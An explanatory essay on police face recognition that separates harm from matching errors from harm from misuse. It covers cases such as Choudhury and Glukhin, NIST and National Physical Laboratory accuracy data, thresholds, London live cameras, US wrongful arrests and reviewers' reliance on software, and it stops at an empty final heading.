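# When capability gains shift AI harm from error to misuse: face recognition as a precedent

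## What is the difference between harm from error and harm from misuse?

Face recognition is software that estimates how alike two faces are. Phones use it to check who is holding them, border gates to compare travellers with their passports, and police forces to identify strangers on video or find wanted people in crowds. People who object to police use have two different worries. The software may identify the wrong person, or it may identify the right person for an official who has no legitimate reason to look. Similar worries arise in disputes over DNA databases, lie detectors and general-purpose AI, meaning models such as large language models that perform many kinds of task.

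In January 2026, police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton and arrested him for a burglary in a city he had never visited. Face-scanning software had misidentified him as another man of south Asian heritage, according to Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Officers held him for close to ten hours and released him at two in the morning.

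Nikolay Glukhin was harmed because the police identified him correctly. In August 2019 he rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom prosecutors had charged over repeated protests. Police found pictures of the trip on a public Telegram channel. The pictures didn't give his name, but police identified him in less than two days. A week after the trip they arrested him at a station. According to Glukhin, they told him that the underground's face recognition cameras had identified him. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for demonstrating without giving notice.

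The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), had to infer that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The government never denied that they had used it, and nobody offered another explanation for how quickly the police identified Glukhin. The judges were willing to assume that the police had the legitimate aim of preventing crime. They still held that Russia had violated Glukhin's right to private life, because he had protested peacefully and endangered no one.

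### From image to match

The software starts from an image, such as a passport photo, a frame of CCTV or a picture from social media. It finds and isolates each face in the image, then turns the face's features into a set of numbers called a template. A template is specific to the image it came from, so two photographs of the same woman give two templates. The software then compares the new template with templates the operator already holds and gives each comparison a similarity score, which rises as the faces look more alike.

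A score alone cannot establish whether two photographs show the same person, because photographs of one person never match perfectly and strangers can look alike. The operator therefore sets a threshold, the score above which the software reports a possible match. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, a challenge to police cameras in Cardiff, the Court of Appeal (2020) noted that manufacturers generally suggest a threshold, but that most systems let the user set a different one.

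Unlocking a phone by face uses one-to-one verification, in which the software compares the face at the screen with the face on file. Police mostly use one-to-many identification, which compares an unknown face with a list of known ones.

In live face recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of faces that police have loaded for that day's operation. The High Court (2026) described London's system in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. A score above the threshold generates an alert, and specially trained officers then compare the two images and decide whether the match is good enough to act on. If there is no alert, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's template and blurs their face in the footage that officers see.

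Police use retrospective face recognition after an event to compare an image of an unknown suspect with stored photographs. In Britain, these are mainly custody photos in the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, a trained operator reviews them, and an investigating officer makes further checks. Choudhury's arrest resulted from a search of this kind.

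The US standards agency NIST (2021), which tests face recognition algorithms, sets the threshold, the similarity score a face must reach to be returned, above zero when it measures identification and at zero when it measures investigation. At zero, the software returns the nearest faces whether or not the person is in the database, so a correct identification depends almost entirely on the human who reads the list.

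### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a match reported between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false negatives largely to poor images, such as underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people or pictures from a camera set at the wrong height. False positives happen even with pristine images, mainly because some people look alike, so better cameras would not eliminate them. In 2024, for example, officers in London stopped Shaun Thompson after face recognition software matched him with his brother.

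Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more wanted people, and lowering it does the reverse. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) lets the police choose the balance, so the number of innocent people officers approach is partly a policy choice.

The size of the list matters too. If the software searches a list by making one comparison per face, then NIST gives the expected number of false positives per search as

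*false positives per search = N × FMR*

where *N* is the number of faces on the list and *FMR*, the false match rate, is the chance that a single comparison wrongly links two people. The Home Office guide reports that in laboratory tests the algorithm that London's police use had at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging a passer-by against a watchlist of 10,000 images. That works out at roughly one false match in 60 million comparisons. Run the same software at the same setting against 16.5 million records and the formula predicts about one false match for every four searches. (Some algorithms do not search by simple one-by-one comparison, and for those NIST says the rate has to be measured directly.)

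Error rates can also mislead because they depend on the denominator. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police's live system produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were true, according to POST. The ten false alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts but only 0.0003% of faces scanned. Neither figure includes wanted people the system missed.

### The zero-error test

A reliability objection to a system would disappear if the system made no mistakes, while a use objection would remain or grow stronger. One can tell which kind an objection is by asking whether it would still stand if the face recognition software never linked two different people and never missed a true match.

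A perfectly accurate search would not have harmed Choudhury, because it would have returned either the burglar or no match. Glukhin would still have been harmed, and perfect accuracy would make matters worse for others like him, since a system with no false negatives would find every protester whose photograph reached the police and whose face was on file.

Many real complaints combine both kinds of harm. The Home Office guide lists the main complaints: innocent people should not have to have their faces scanned, the software makes too many mistakes, some versions at some settings misidentify Black, Asian and female faces more often, and police will not use it fairly. Perfect software would eliminate the mistakes, but innocent people would still be scanned. It would also remove only part of the unfairness. Error rates would no longer be unequal, but Thompson told the High Court that cameras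 often go to places with larger Black communities, and perfect software would not change where police put them.

The test covers only errors about identity. Police who have a correct match know who is in the picture, but they can still be wrong about what that person did.

Misuse, a narrower idea than the use objection, is the deliberate use of a working system for a purpose that is unlawful, illegitimate or harmful to others. If a police force scans a shopping street openly, in good faith and within the law, a person can still object to that use, but it is not misuse. Misuse also requires a person with a purpose, unlike misalignment, in which a capable AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend.

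Police chief Philip Smith described a case of harm from misuse in the Evansville Police Department's *EPD Chief Phillip Smith Accepts Officer Resignation for Misconduct* (2024). His department, in Indiana, subscribed to Clearview AI. Smalley, in *Indiana cop who used Clearview AI facial recognition tech for personal reasons*, explains that police upload a photo of a face to Clearview, which searches billions of stored images and links to where the matches appear online. While deciding how many licences to renew, commanders noticed that one officer was running far more searches than his casework could explain. He had entered a real case number to disguise searches for people unconnected to the case. His images came mostly from social media, whereas investigators usually work from live or CCTV images. The officer resigned after Smith suspended him for 21 days without pay and recommended his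 dismissal. Smith did not say whether the matches were correct, but the charge did not depend on their accuracy, and a more accurate Clearview would only have been more useful to the officer.

### Sorting the cases

Two questions, whether the identification is right and whether the purpose is legitimate, give four combinations.

| | Identification right | Identification wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose legitimate** | Police use a phone app to identify a 15-year-old whom they believe to be missing, and take him to safety | Police arrest Alvi Choudhury for a stranger's burglary |
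| **Purpose not legitimate** | Moscow police trace and arrest Nikolay Glukhin for a peaceful protest | Security forces move against a peaceful assembly after a faulty match |

The example of the missing teenager comes from the Home Office guide, which naturally picks cases that went well, though there is no reason to doubt that such cases are common. The bottom right-hand box, unlike the others, contains a warning rather than an event. The European Court of Human Rights quoted a 2020 report in which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights said that faulty live identification could lead to undue interventions in peaceful assemblies. Greater accuracy would help bystanders in that situation by preventing mistaken identifications, but it would also make protesters easier to identify.

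The two categories overlap somewhat. Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, is suing over his arrest for a crime committed in a city he had never been to. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), the police relied on a false face recognition match to get a warrant and concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime. If that is right, his arrest resulted from a software error followed by police misconduct.

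A laboratory can measure how often face recognition matches are correct, but whether a use is legitimate is a matter of judgement that the parties often dispute. In January 2026, Nicole Cleland was following federal immigration agents in Minnesota with a neighbourhood group. She said in a court declaration that a Border Patrol agent told her he had facial recognition, as Bloomberg Government's *Woman Says Anti-ICE Activity Cost Global Entry Credentials* (2026) reported. Three days after the encounter, the government revoked her membership of Global Entry, its fast-track scheme for travellers. She is now suing. Government Executive's *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents* (2026) reported the agency's reply that it does not revoke people's memberships for exercising their right to free speech. Neither side seems to think the agent misidentified her. They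 disagree about what the government did with her name and why, which no accuracy test could settle.

Face recognition can cause harm without matching anyone, by deterring people from attending public events. Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the High Court that she stayed away from a demonstration at the King's Coronation after the police announced that they would use live face recognition there, and that she avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason. Carlo campaigns against the technology, so her choices are weak evidence of what most people do. But many people could be affected. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission counted 1,707,194 people whose faces the Metropolitan Police's cameras had analysed in 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, against watchlists that averaged 15,537 names.

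British judges have given this kind of harm little weight. In *Bridges* the Court of Appeal found that the effect on a passer-by who was not on the watchlist and was not stopped was negligible, and held that it did not become weightier because many others had the same experience. That reasoning fits a person who walks past the camera and forgets it better than someone who stays away because of it.

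### The claim to be tested

These distinctions underlie a larger claim that as accuracy rises, harm shifts from error to misuse, and rules aimed at error stop protecting people. Glukhin's case is good evidence for the part about rules, because the police could have met any accuracy standard and still arrested him.

The claim that harm shifts from error to misuse is harder to establish, because misuse is much older than accurate face recognition. The Marshall Project (2026) recalls an Associated Press investigation from a decade ago that found hundreds of cases in which officers had used confidential police databases to look up romantic partners, neighbours, journalists or business associates. Misuse could therefore be continuing much as before and only look larger as errors fall. The Marshall Project expects the potential for abuse to grow as police systems become faster and more detailed,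 which is plausible but doesn't measure how much abuse occurs. A falling error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors if police scan more faces against longer lists.

The claim holds in full only if better software leads to more misuse, or more serious misuse, than worse software did, and if the rules people wrote to address mistakes fail once mistakes become rare. Either part could be true without the other.

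## How accurate has face recognition become?

When a recent, leading algorithm compares clear photographs, face recognition makes far fewer errors than it did a few years ago. The improvement is smaller or harder to measure with older software, on poor images, and for some groups of people.

### Two early tests of a different task

The best-known evidence of error concerns software that guesses whether a person in a photograph is male or female, rather than who they are. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by skin tone. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

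Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same pictures through the companies' updated products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out, and these misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Public criticism probably helped, since the companies it named had improved, while Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those the first study found.

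None of this software was designed to identify people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for NIST, objected that people widely cited the two results against face recognition. A gender classifier sorts a single photograph into categories its developer has fixed, whereas face recognition compares two photographs, so the error rate of one is weak evidence of the error rate of the other.

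### The 2019 NIST study

Grother and colleagues measured differences between groups in recognition itself by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US government files of mugshots, applications for visas and immigration benefits, and border crossings. Each algorithm used the same threshold for everyone, as most working systems do.

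False negative rates usually differed between demographic groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had more false positives than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged people.

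Two exceptions suggest that these gaps were not inherent in the technology. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs affect these rates. Some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms also showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

NIST (2019) also found that for at least 5% of images searched against large databases, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide.

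### The best algorithms and the rest

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the best error rate in NIST's tests fell threefold between 2020 and 2025 for comparing two good portraits and fivefold for searching 1.6 million mugshots. By 2025 the best search algorithm missed a person who was on file in about one in 2,000 searches. At the same threshold, about one in 300 searches for someone who was not on file returned a wrong person. Over several decades errors have roughly halved every two years, equivalent to a five- to sixfold fall every five years, so recent progress has been slower.

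Accuracy has continued to improve since. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in NIST's latest test for every type of mugshot search, including one against 12 million people. It also claimed to have cut its errors in searches that match visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The company published no error rates with the announcement, so it is unclear how many errors remain.

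In a talk that June, *Face Recognition*, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) described using ten algorithms to search for his own 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people. Pictures of him in shadow, in full profile and with his head tilted steeply all returned the portrait first, with a high score. Nearly every algorithm failed on a few other photographs. He concluded that a search will always succeed if the algorithm is recent and leading, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new image is genuine and has only limited flaws. He added caveats for twins, covered faces and differences between groups.

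Accuracy depends heavily on the algorithm. Grother also compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. One from 2014 gave a score that almost half of all pairs of strangers would reach, so it was useless as evidence of identity. An organisation that doesn't update its software keeps the old error rate. Even current products vary widely. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported as good news that one company's new algorithm had climbed from 289th to 178th in a NIST category in January 2026.

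Algorithms differ just as much in how evenly their errors fall across demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a search algorithm that produced false positives for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. Another algorithm's rate for every group was within three times its rate for Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the test database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so there were more chances of finding an East Asian lookalike. But if the algorithm makes one comparison per face, the database explains only a factor of about 3.4, and the software is still roughly 60 times worse at telling East Asian women apart.

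A face recognition system can be accurate overall and still make more errors for some groups than others. The Federation of American Scientists found that the top-performing system in March 2025, when comparing two portraits, wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 among West African women over 65. Some of that gap may be noise, because the narrowest groups have the fewest photographs and a mislabelled picture counts as a false match. The chief scientist of a leading company told the Federation that in practice he sees results differ between races by a factor of about 1.5.

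The trade publication Biometric Update is more optimistic. According to its article *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups. That is probably true of some of them, but when the Federation followed leading developers through successive versions, some had narrowed the gap considerably and others had widened it.

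### Why laboratory scores don't carry over

Most of these results come from photographs of people facing a camera and keeping still. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, give three reasons why face recognition is harder on a street or in a railway station. Cameras there catch faces that are blurred, badly lit or half hidden by sunglasses. Some real databases hold hundreds of millions of faces, compared with at most 12 million in NIST's mugshot test. The people in the tests also differ from the people on the street. The British trial that London's police rely on, for example, included few 12- to 18-year-olds and no younger children.

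Even a modest drop in image quality makes face recognition much less accurate. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best mugshot algorithm missed one person in 500 under better conditions, but about one in 30 when matching pictures from a self-service kiosk with visa photographs. Kiosk pictures are still much better than most CCTV images.

Poor images can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother showed that software gave a high score to two different people when one of the images measured only 32 by 24 pixels. Such an image is far from anything the software was built to handle, and scores for pairs of different people rise. If an operator chose the threshold using clear portraits, the software will then return more false matches.

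NIST accepts that its collection doesn't include every kind of bad photograph, but disputes that bad photographs are the main cause of unequal false positive rates, since the rates are also unequal with good portraits. It attributes the gap to developers training on too narrow a range of faces and not training their algorithms to equalise the rates. Poor images may make the gap larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm. Nobody can yet measure this effect well, because there is no large collection of surveillance images in which researchers know who each person is.

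### The Police National Database

British police search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month. In December 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, published a test of the Cognitec software they were using. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive rates the laboratory measured at a low threshold. A false positive rate here is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned someone else.

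| Person in the search photograph | False positive rate | Roughly one search in |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 2,500 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 25 |
| Black | 5.5% | 18 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 250 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 10 |

The false match rate for Black women was almost 250 times the rate for white people, and the average for all Black people hides most of that gap. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said it had no evidence that the flaw had harmed anyone, but that this was "more by luck than design". The next month, police arrested Alvi Choudhury after a false match, although one arrest is not enough to tell whether the imbalance was to blame.

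The government had already bought a replacement from IDEMIA. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the laboratory found that this software can search accurately at settings where results do not vary significantly between groups. The finding applies only if police use those settings, which they are free to change. They adopted a stricter threshold for the old software and then reversed the decision.

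### Live cameras in London

Results on the street have also improved. An independent review of the Metropolitan Police's early trials could confirm only eight of 42 matches, according to Canmetin and colleagues. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned 3,147,436 faces, and only ten of its 2,077 alerts were false. Officers did not stop four of those ten people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force made 962 arrests from the deployments, none after a false alert.

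Eight of the ten were Black. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the passers-by were Black. If false alerts fell on passers-by at random and half of them were Black, eight or more out of ten would happen about one time in 18. If a quarter were Black, it would happen about one time in 2,400. So chance is a plausible explanation only if about half the passers-by were Black. Biased software could also explain the imbalance, and so could the watchlist. Most false matches link people of similar background, so a watchlist with many Black faces would produce more false alerts for Black passers-by.

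British Transport Police cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces in a pilot at London stations and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). At the Metropolitan Police's rates, a crowd of that size would produce about one false alert and more than 200 correct ones. Either almost nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras or the software missed them, and the published figures don't show which. The share of alerts that are correct therefore depends heavily on whom police look for and where, as well as on the software.

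### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Two ACLU lawyers, Yu and Wessler, count at least 14 people whom American police have wrongfully arrested after false face recognition matches (*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, 2026). Most of them are Black. The AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* lists another alleged case, in which a Kentucky detective's reliance on a false match led to the arrest of a Nebraska man.

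Kimberlee Williams, the latest addition to the ACLU's list, spent six months in jail for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and one recipient ran a search and replied with her name. Detectives compared the two faces themselves, thought they looked alike, and did not check whether she could have been in Maryland.

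Better software would prevent only some of these arrests. If police search without a threshold and the culprit is not in the database, even the best algorithm returns a list of innocent people. Police then have to rule them out. In at least seven cases, they put the software's candidate in a photo line-up, and a witness picked out the lookalike. Officers also overlooked obvious differences. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police wanted.

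The dates of the 14 arrests show no decline. Three took place in 2019 and 2020, four in 2021 and 2022, four in 2023 and 2024, and three in 2025 alone. Cases can take years to become public, as Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest did, so the recent figures may well rise. The list cannot yield an error rate without a count of the searches police ran each year.

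## Does total harm fall when the error rate falls?

Police can make fewer mistakes per search and still arrest as many innocent people each year if they search more often. An error rate is calculated per scan or per search. Total harm also depends on the number of scans and searches, and some of it comes from scans and matches that contain no error.

One way to add up the harms of live face recognition over a year is

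*H = N(s + f·h + t·m·g)*

where *H* is total harm. The Metropolitan Police's figures for the year to September 2025 supply some of the other quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Metropolitan Police |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Faces scanned | 3,147,436 |
| *s* | Harm of being scanned, whatever the result | Unknown |
| *f* | False alerts per face | About 1 in 315,000 |
| *h* | Harm per false alert | No stop, or under five minutes with an officer |
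| *t* | Correct identifications per face | About 1 in 1,500 |
| *m* | Share of correct identifications that someone puts to improper use | Unknown |
| *g* | Harm of each improper use | Unknown |

Objections about reliability concern the term *f·h*. With perfect software, *f* would be zero and total harm would be *H = N(s + t·m·g)*, which depends on how much the police scan and what they do with correct matches.

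People disagree most about *s*. Someone who thinks it harmless to walk past a camera that deletes the result at once will set it to zero. Big Brother Watch (2025), which said live face recognition risks making London feel like an "open prison", would set it high. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial at London stations. The trial scanned more than 500,000 faces and led to one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. It did next to no harm if *s* is zero, but if *s* is even slightly above zero, scanning probably accounts for most of the harm.

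### More scanning at a lower error rate

Suppose new software cuts the Metropolitan Police's false alerts per face scanned to a tenth, and the force then scans twenty times as many faces, with everything else unchanged.

| | Year to September 2025 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3.1 million | 63 million |
| False alerts | 10 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 2,067 | 41,340 |
| False alerts as a share of all alerts | 0.48% | 0.05% |

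The force could truthfully say that its system was ten times more accurate, but its cameras would wrongly flag twice as many people. The harm of scanning would grow twentyfold, as would the harm of misuse if officers behaved as before.

If scanning grows by a factor of *k* and the error rate falls by a factor of *r*, the number of false alerts changes by a factor of *k/r*, so it rises whenever *k* is greater than *r*.

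Total harm can rise sooner than that. If a share *e* of the original harm came from false alerts, total harm changes by a factor of *k(1 − e + e/r)*. After a tenfold fall in the error rate, the police could scan about 5.3 times as many faces before total harm passed its old level if false alerts had caused nine-tenths of the original harm, but only about 1.8 times as many if they had caused half. So people who agree about every error rate can still disagree about whether better software reduces harm, because they disagree about how much of the original harm came from error.

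In this example, misuse would also make up a larger share of the harm after the change, even if no officer behaved any worse. In the year to September 2025, improper uses would have outnumbered false alerts if officers had misused more than about one correct alert in 207. After the change, one in 2,067 would be enough. A growing share of harm from misuse is therefore not evidence that accurate software tempts people to misuse it.

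Better software also raises *t*, because it misses fewer people. The effect is small for live cameras. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that one product recognised listed volunteers on 89% of their walks past the cameras, so a perfect product would recognise them only about an eighth more often. Searches of stored photographs had more room to improve. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that when the Home Office upgraded the Police National Database's algorithm in 2021, its tests showed a sevenfold increase in correct matches.

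Use is growing but has not yet increased twentyfold. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed cameras fixed to street furniture such as lampposts, and the police made 173 arrests. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported plans to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. At Croydon's pace, one site would add almost a third to the number of faces the whole force scanned in 2024–25 if it ran for a full year, and about 64 such sites would bring the total to twenty times that number. Only 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition in March 2026, according to POST. Police also ran a little over half a million searches of the Police National Database between 2018 and 2024, and they now run 25,000 a month, about four times the average for those years.

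In London, the error rate has probably fallen faster than scanning has grown. Reviewers could confirm so few matches from the early trials that those trials may have produced more false alerts than a whole year in which police scanned three million faces. South East Londoner, a local news site, reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Whether the trend lasts depends on how fast the Metropolitan Police expands its scanning, and low error rates help it argue for expansion. It announced that it would increase deployments each week in the same statement that reported its low false alert rate.

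Under a limit on the false alert rate, the total number of false alerts can still grow as police scan more people. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for forces in England and Wales, advises keeping false alerts below one per 1,000 people scanned in most scenarios. At the Metropolitan Police's scanning volume, that would allow about 3,100 false alerts a year, and at twenty times that volume, about 63,000.

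### Longer lists

The false alert rate also depends on how many faces the software compares with each passer-by. Let *q* be the false match rate and *W* the number of faces on the list. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them avoid one with probability (1 − *q*)^*W*. The chance that a search returns at least one false match is therefore

*P = 1 − (1 − q)^W*

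At a false match rate of one in 100 million, about 0.01% of searches against a list of 10,000 faces give a false match. With the same software and threshold, a list of 60 million raises the share to about 45%. To keep it at 0.01% with the larger list, the operator would need a false match rate 6,000 times lower, which means better software, a stricter threshold or both.

The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, but in real systems they are not. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test, 401 volunteers each walked past police cameras about ten times while the software compared them with 180,000 custody photographs. At a threshold that some forces have used, the software produced seven false alerts involving only three people. If false alerts were spread at random, seven of them would fall on seven different people about 95% of the time. Some people resemble someone on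 the list, and the cameras will flag them repeatedly. The average chance of a false match is therefore somewhat lower than the formula gives, but for a few people it is far higher.

Differences between groups distort the result too. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Police National Database's software on a list of 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.80, 2.7% of searches for people not on the list returned someone else. For the roughly 19 million images in the real database, the formula turns that 2.7% into 94%. But the average hides a rate of 0.04% for white people and 9.9% for Black women. Worked out separately, the formula gives about 4% for white people and near certainty for Black women. (The white figure rests on about one false match, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.)

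Longer lists also make each false match more convincing, which raises *h*. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) asked 104 students to act as witnesses. Each student studied photographs of a man until they could tell his pictures from those of similar-looking men. A minute later they looked through six photographs, one at a time, and said whether he was among them. In some line-ups, the researchers replaced him with the closest lookalike that face recognition software found in a set of police photographs.

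When the software had searched 500 or 5,000 photographs, the students picked the innocent lookalike about 8% of the time. When it had searched 24,000, they picked him 20% of the time. They were also more confident in their mistaken choices with the largest set, averaging 6.2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.4 for the set of 5,000. The experiment used only eight target faces, all of them Black men, and the students had seen photographs rather than a crime, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real witnesses. But the effect may well be stronger in practice, because police search far larger databases. Argueta and colleagues note that the search behind the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered 49 million photographs.

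### Thresholds as a choice

The National Physical Laboratory's test of the Police National Database's software shows what operators trade away when they set the threshold.

| Threshold | Listed people it finds | Searches for unlisted people that return someone | The same for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% |
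| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% |

British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software returned wrong matches more often for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. According to a council document obtained by Wilding and Boffey, the higher threshold had turned "a once effective tactic" into one of limited benefit.

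In complaining, the forces assumed that the lost leads were good ones. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only seven percentage points of true matches, much less than the 42-point fall the police saw. Many of the lost leads may have been innocent lookalikes. CCTV pictures may also score lower than the laboratory's clear photographs, so that a strict threshold discards many more true matches than it did in the laboratory. Both probably contributed, but the police would need to check what became of the leads to know how much. Either way, they had a setting that reduced the harm to innocent people and decided that it lost them too many leads.

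The Home Office also chose to keep using old software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the database was running version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available. The manufacturer claims, plausibly, that its upgrades since then have improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias.

Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the replacement software from IDEMIA found every listed person in its laboratory test and returned no false matches for any group across a wide range of thresholds. With software this accurate, a police force could have the bias reduction of 2024 without losing leads. The result may weaken on a list of 19 million and on poor images, where a strict threshold could again mean losing leads.

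### Do people check an accurate system less carefully?

The Home Office's main answer to the database's errors is human review after each search. Careful checking keeps *h* low, but if reviewers check less carefully because the software is usually right, *h* will rise as *f* falls and offset some of the gain.

Comparing faces is hard even for alert reviewers. People comparing two unfamiliar faces are often right only 70–80% of the time, according to Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. In one study passport officers did no better than untrained people, although specialist facial examiners do much better.

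Rare errors are harder to catch. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. People missed 25% of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. In 1,000 pairs, that is about 125 missed mismatches in the first case and about 50 in the second. People were much less vigilant when mismatches were rare, but they missed fewer in total.

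Mueller and colleagues then tested what happens when people get help from very accurate software. They showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 were mismatches. Participants judged each pair first on their own and then with a real algorithm's answer. They knew the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier tests, and it was right about every pair in the experiment. Everyone could have scored 100% by copying it, but nobody did, because people often overruled it. Even so, those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" from the software became more inclined to say "match" within the first 40 pairs, and they missed more of the mismatches. Those who also saw how similar the software rated the faces shifted less. Because the software never made a mistake, the experiment could not measure how often people would have caught one.

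Other experiments gave people software that made mistakes. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes one in which a made-up algorithm was wrong on 20% of pairs. People did worse on those pairs, even when the researchers had told them to ignore its answers. They also relied on the algorithm more under time pressure, which matters for live face recognition, where an officer has seconds to compare two pictures before the person walks away. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, reviewers relied more on the software when masks hid part of the face, and felt just as confident as before.

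People also err in the opposite direction. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, report that people working with accurate simulated software did worse on average than the software alone, because they rejected its correct answers, failed to correct its errors, or both. Research on general AI models is similarly mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on questions where an AI model's confidence was low, people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more often than not. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review which found that under-reliance on AI is more common than over-reliance.

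The volunteers in these face matching experiments had little at stake, and a police operator may be more careful or more tired. When police used live face recognition cameras in London, officers didn't stop four of the ten people the software wrongly flagged. Their review may have caught some of the errors, but ten cases are too few to estimate a rate.

Reduced vigilance probably offsets some, but not all, of the gain from better software. The greater danger is that the remaining errors are harder to see, so even an attentive reviewer can miss them. Argueta and colleagues cite a comparison in which examiners were less accurate with newer algorithms than with older ones, because the newer algorithms returned candidates who looked more like the person in the picture.

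British police may soon know more about how often face recognition searches lead to wrongful arrests. As of November 2025, forces had reported none from searches of the Police National Database. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury two months later. The government had already ordered an inspection of how police use these searches, and in March 2026 a minister said the inspectors would look at whether there had been any wrongful arrests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026).

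### What the model leaves out

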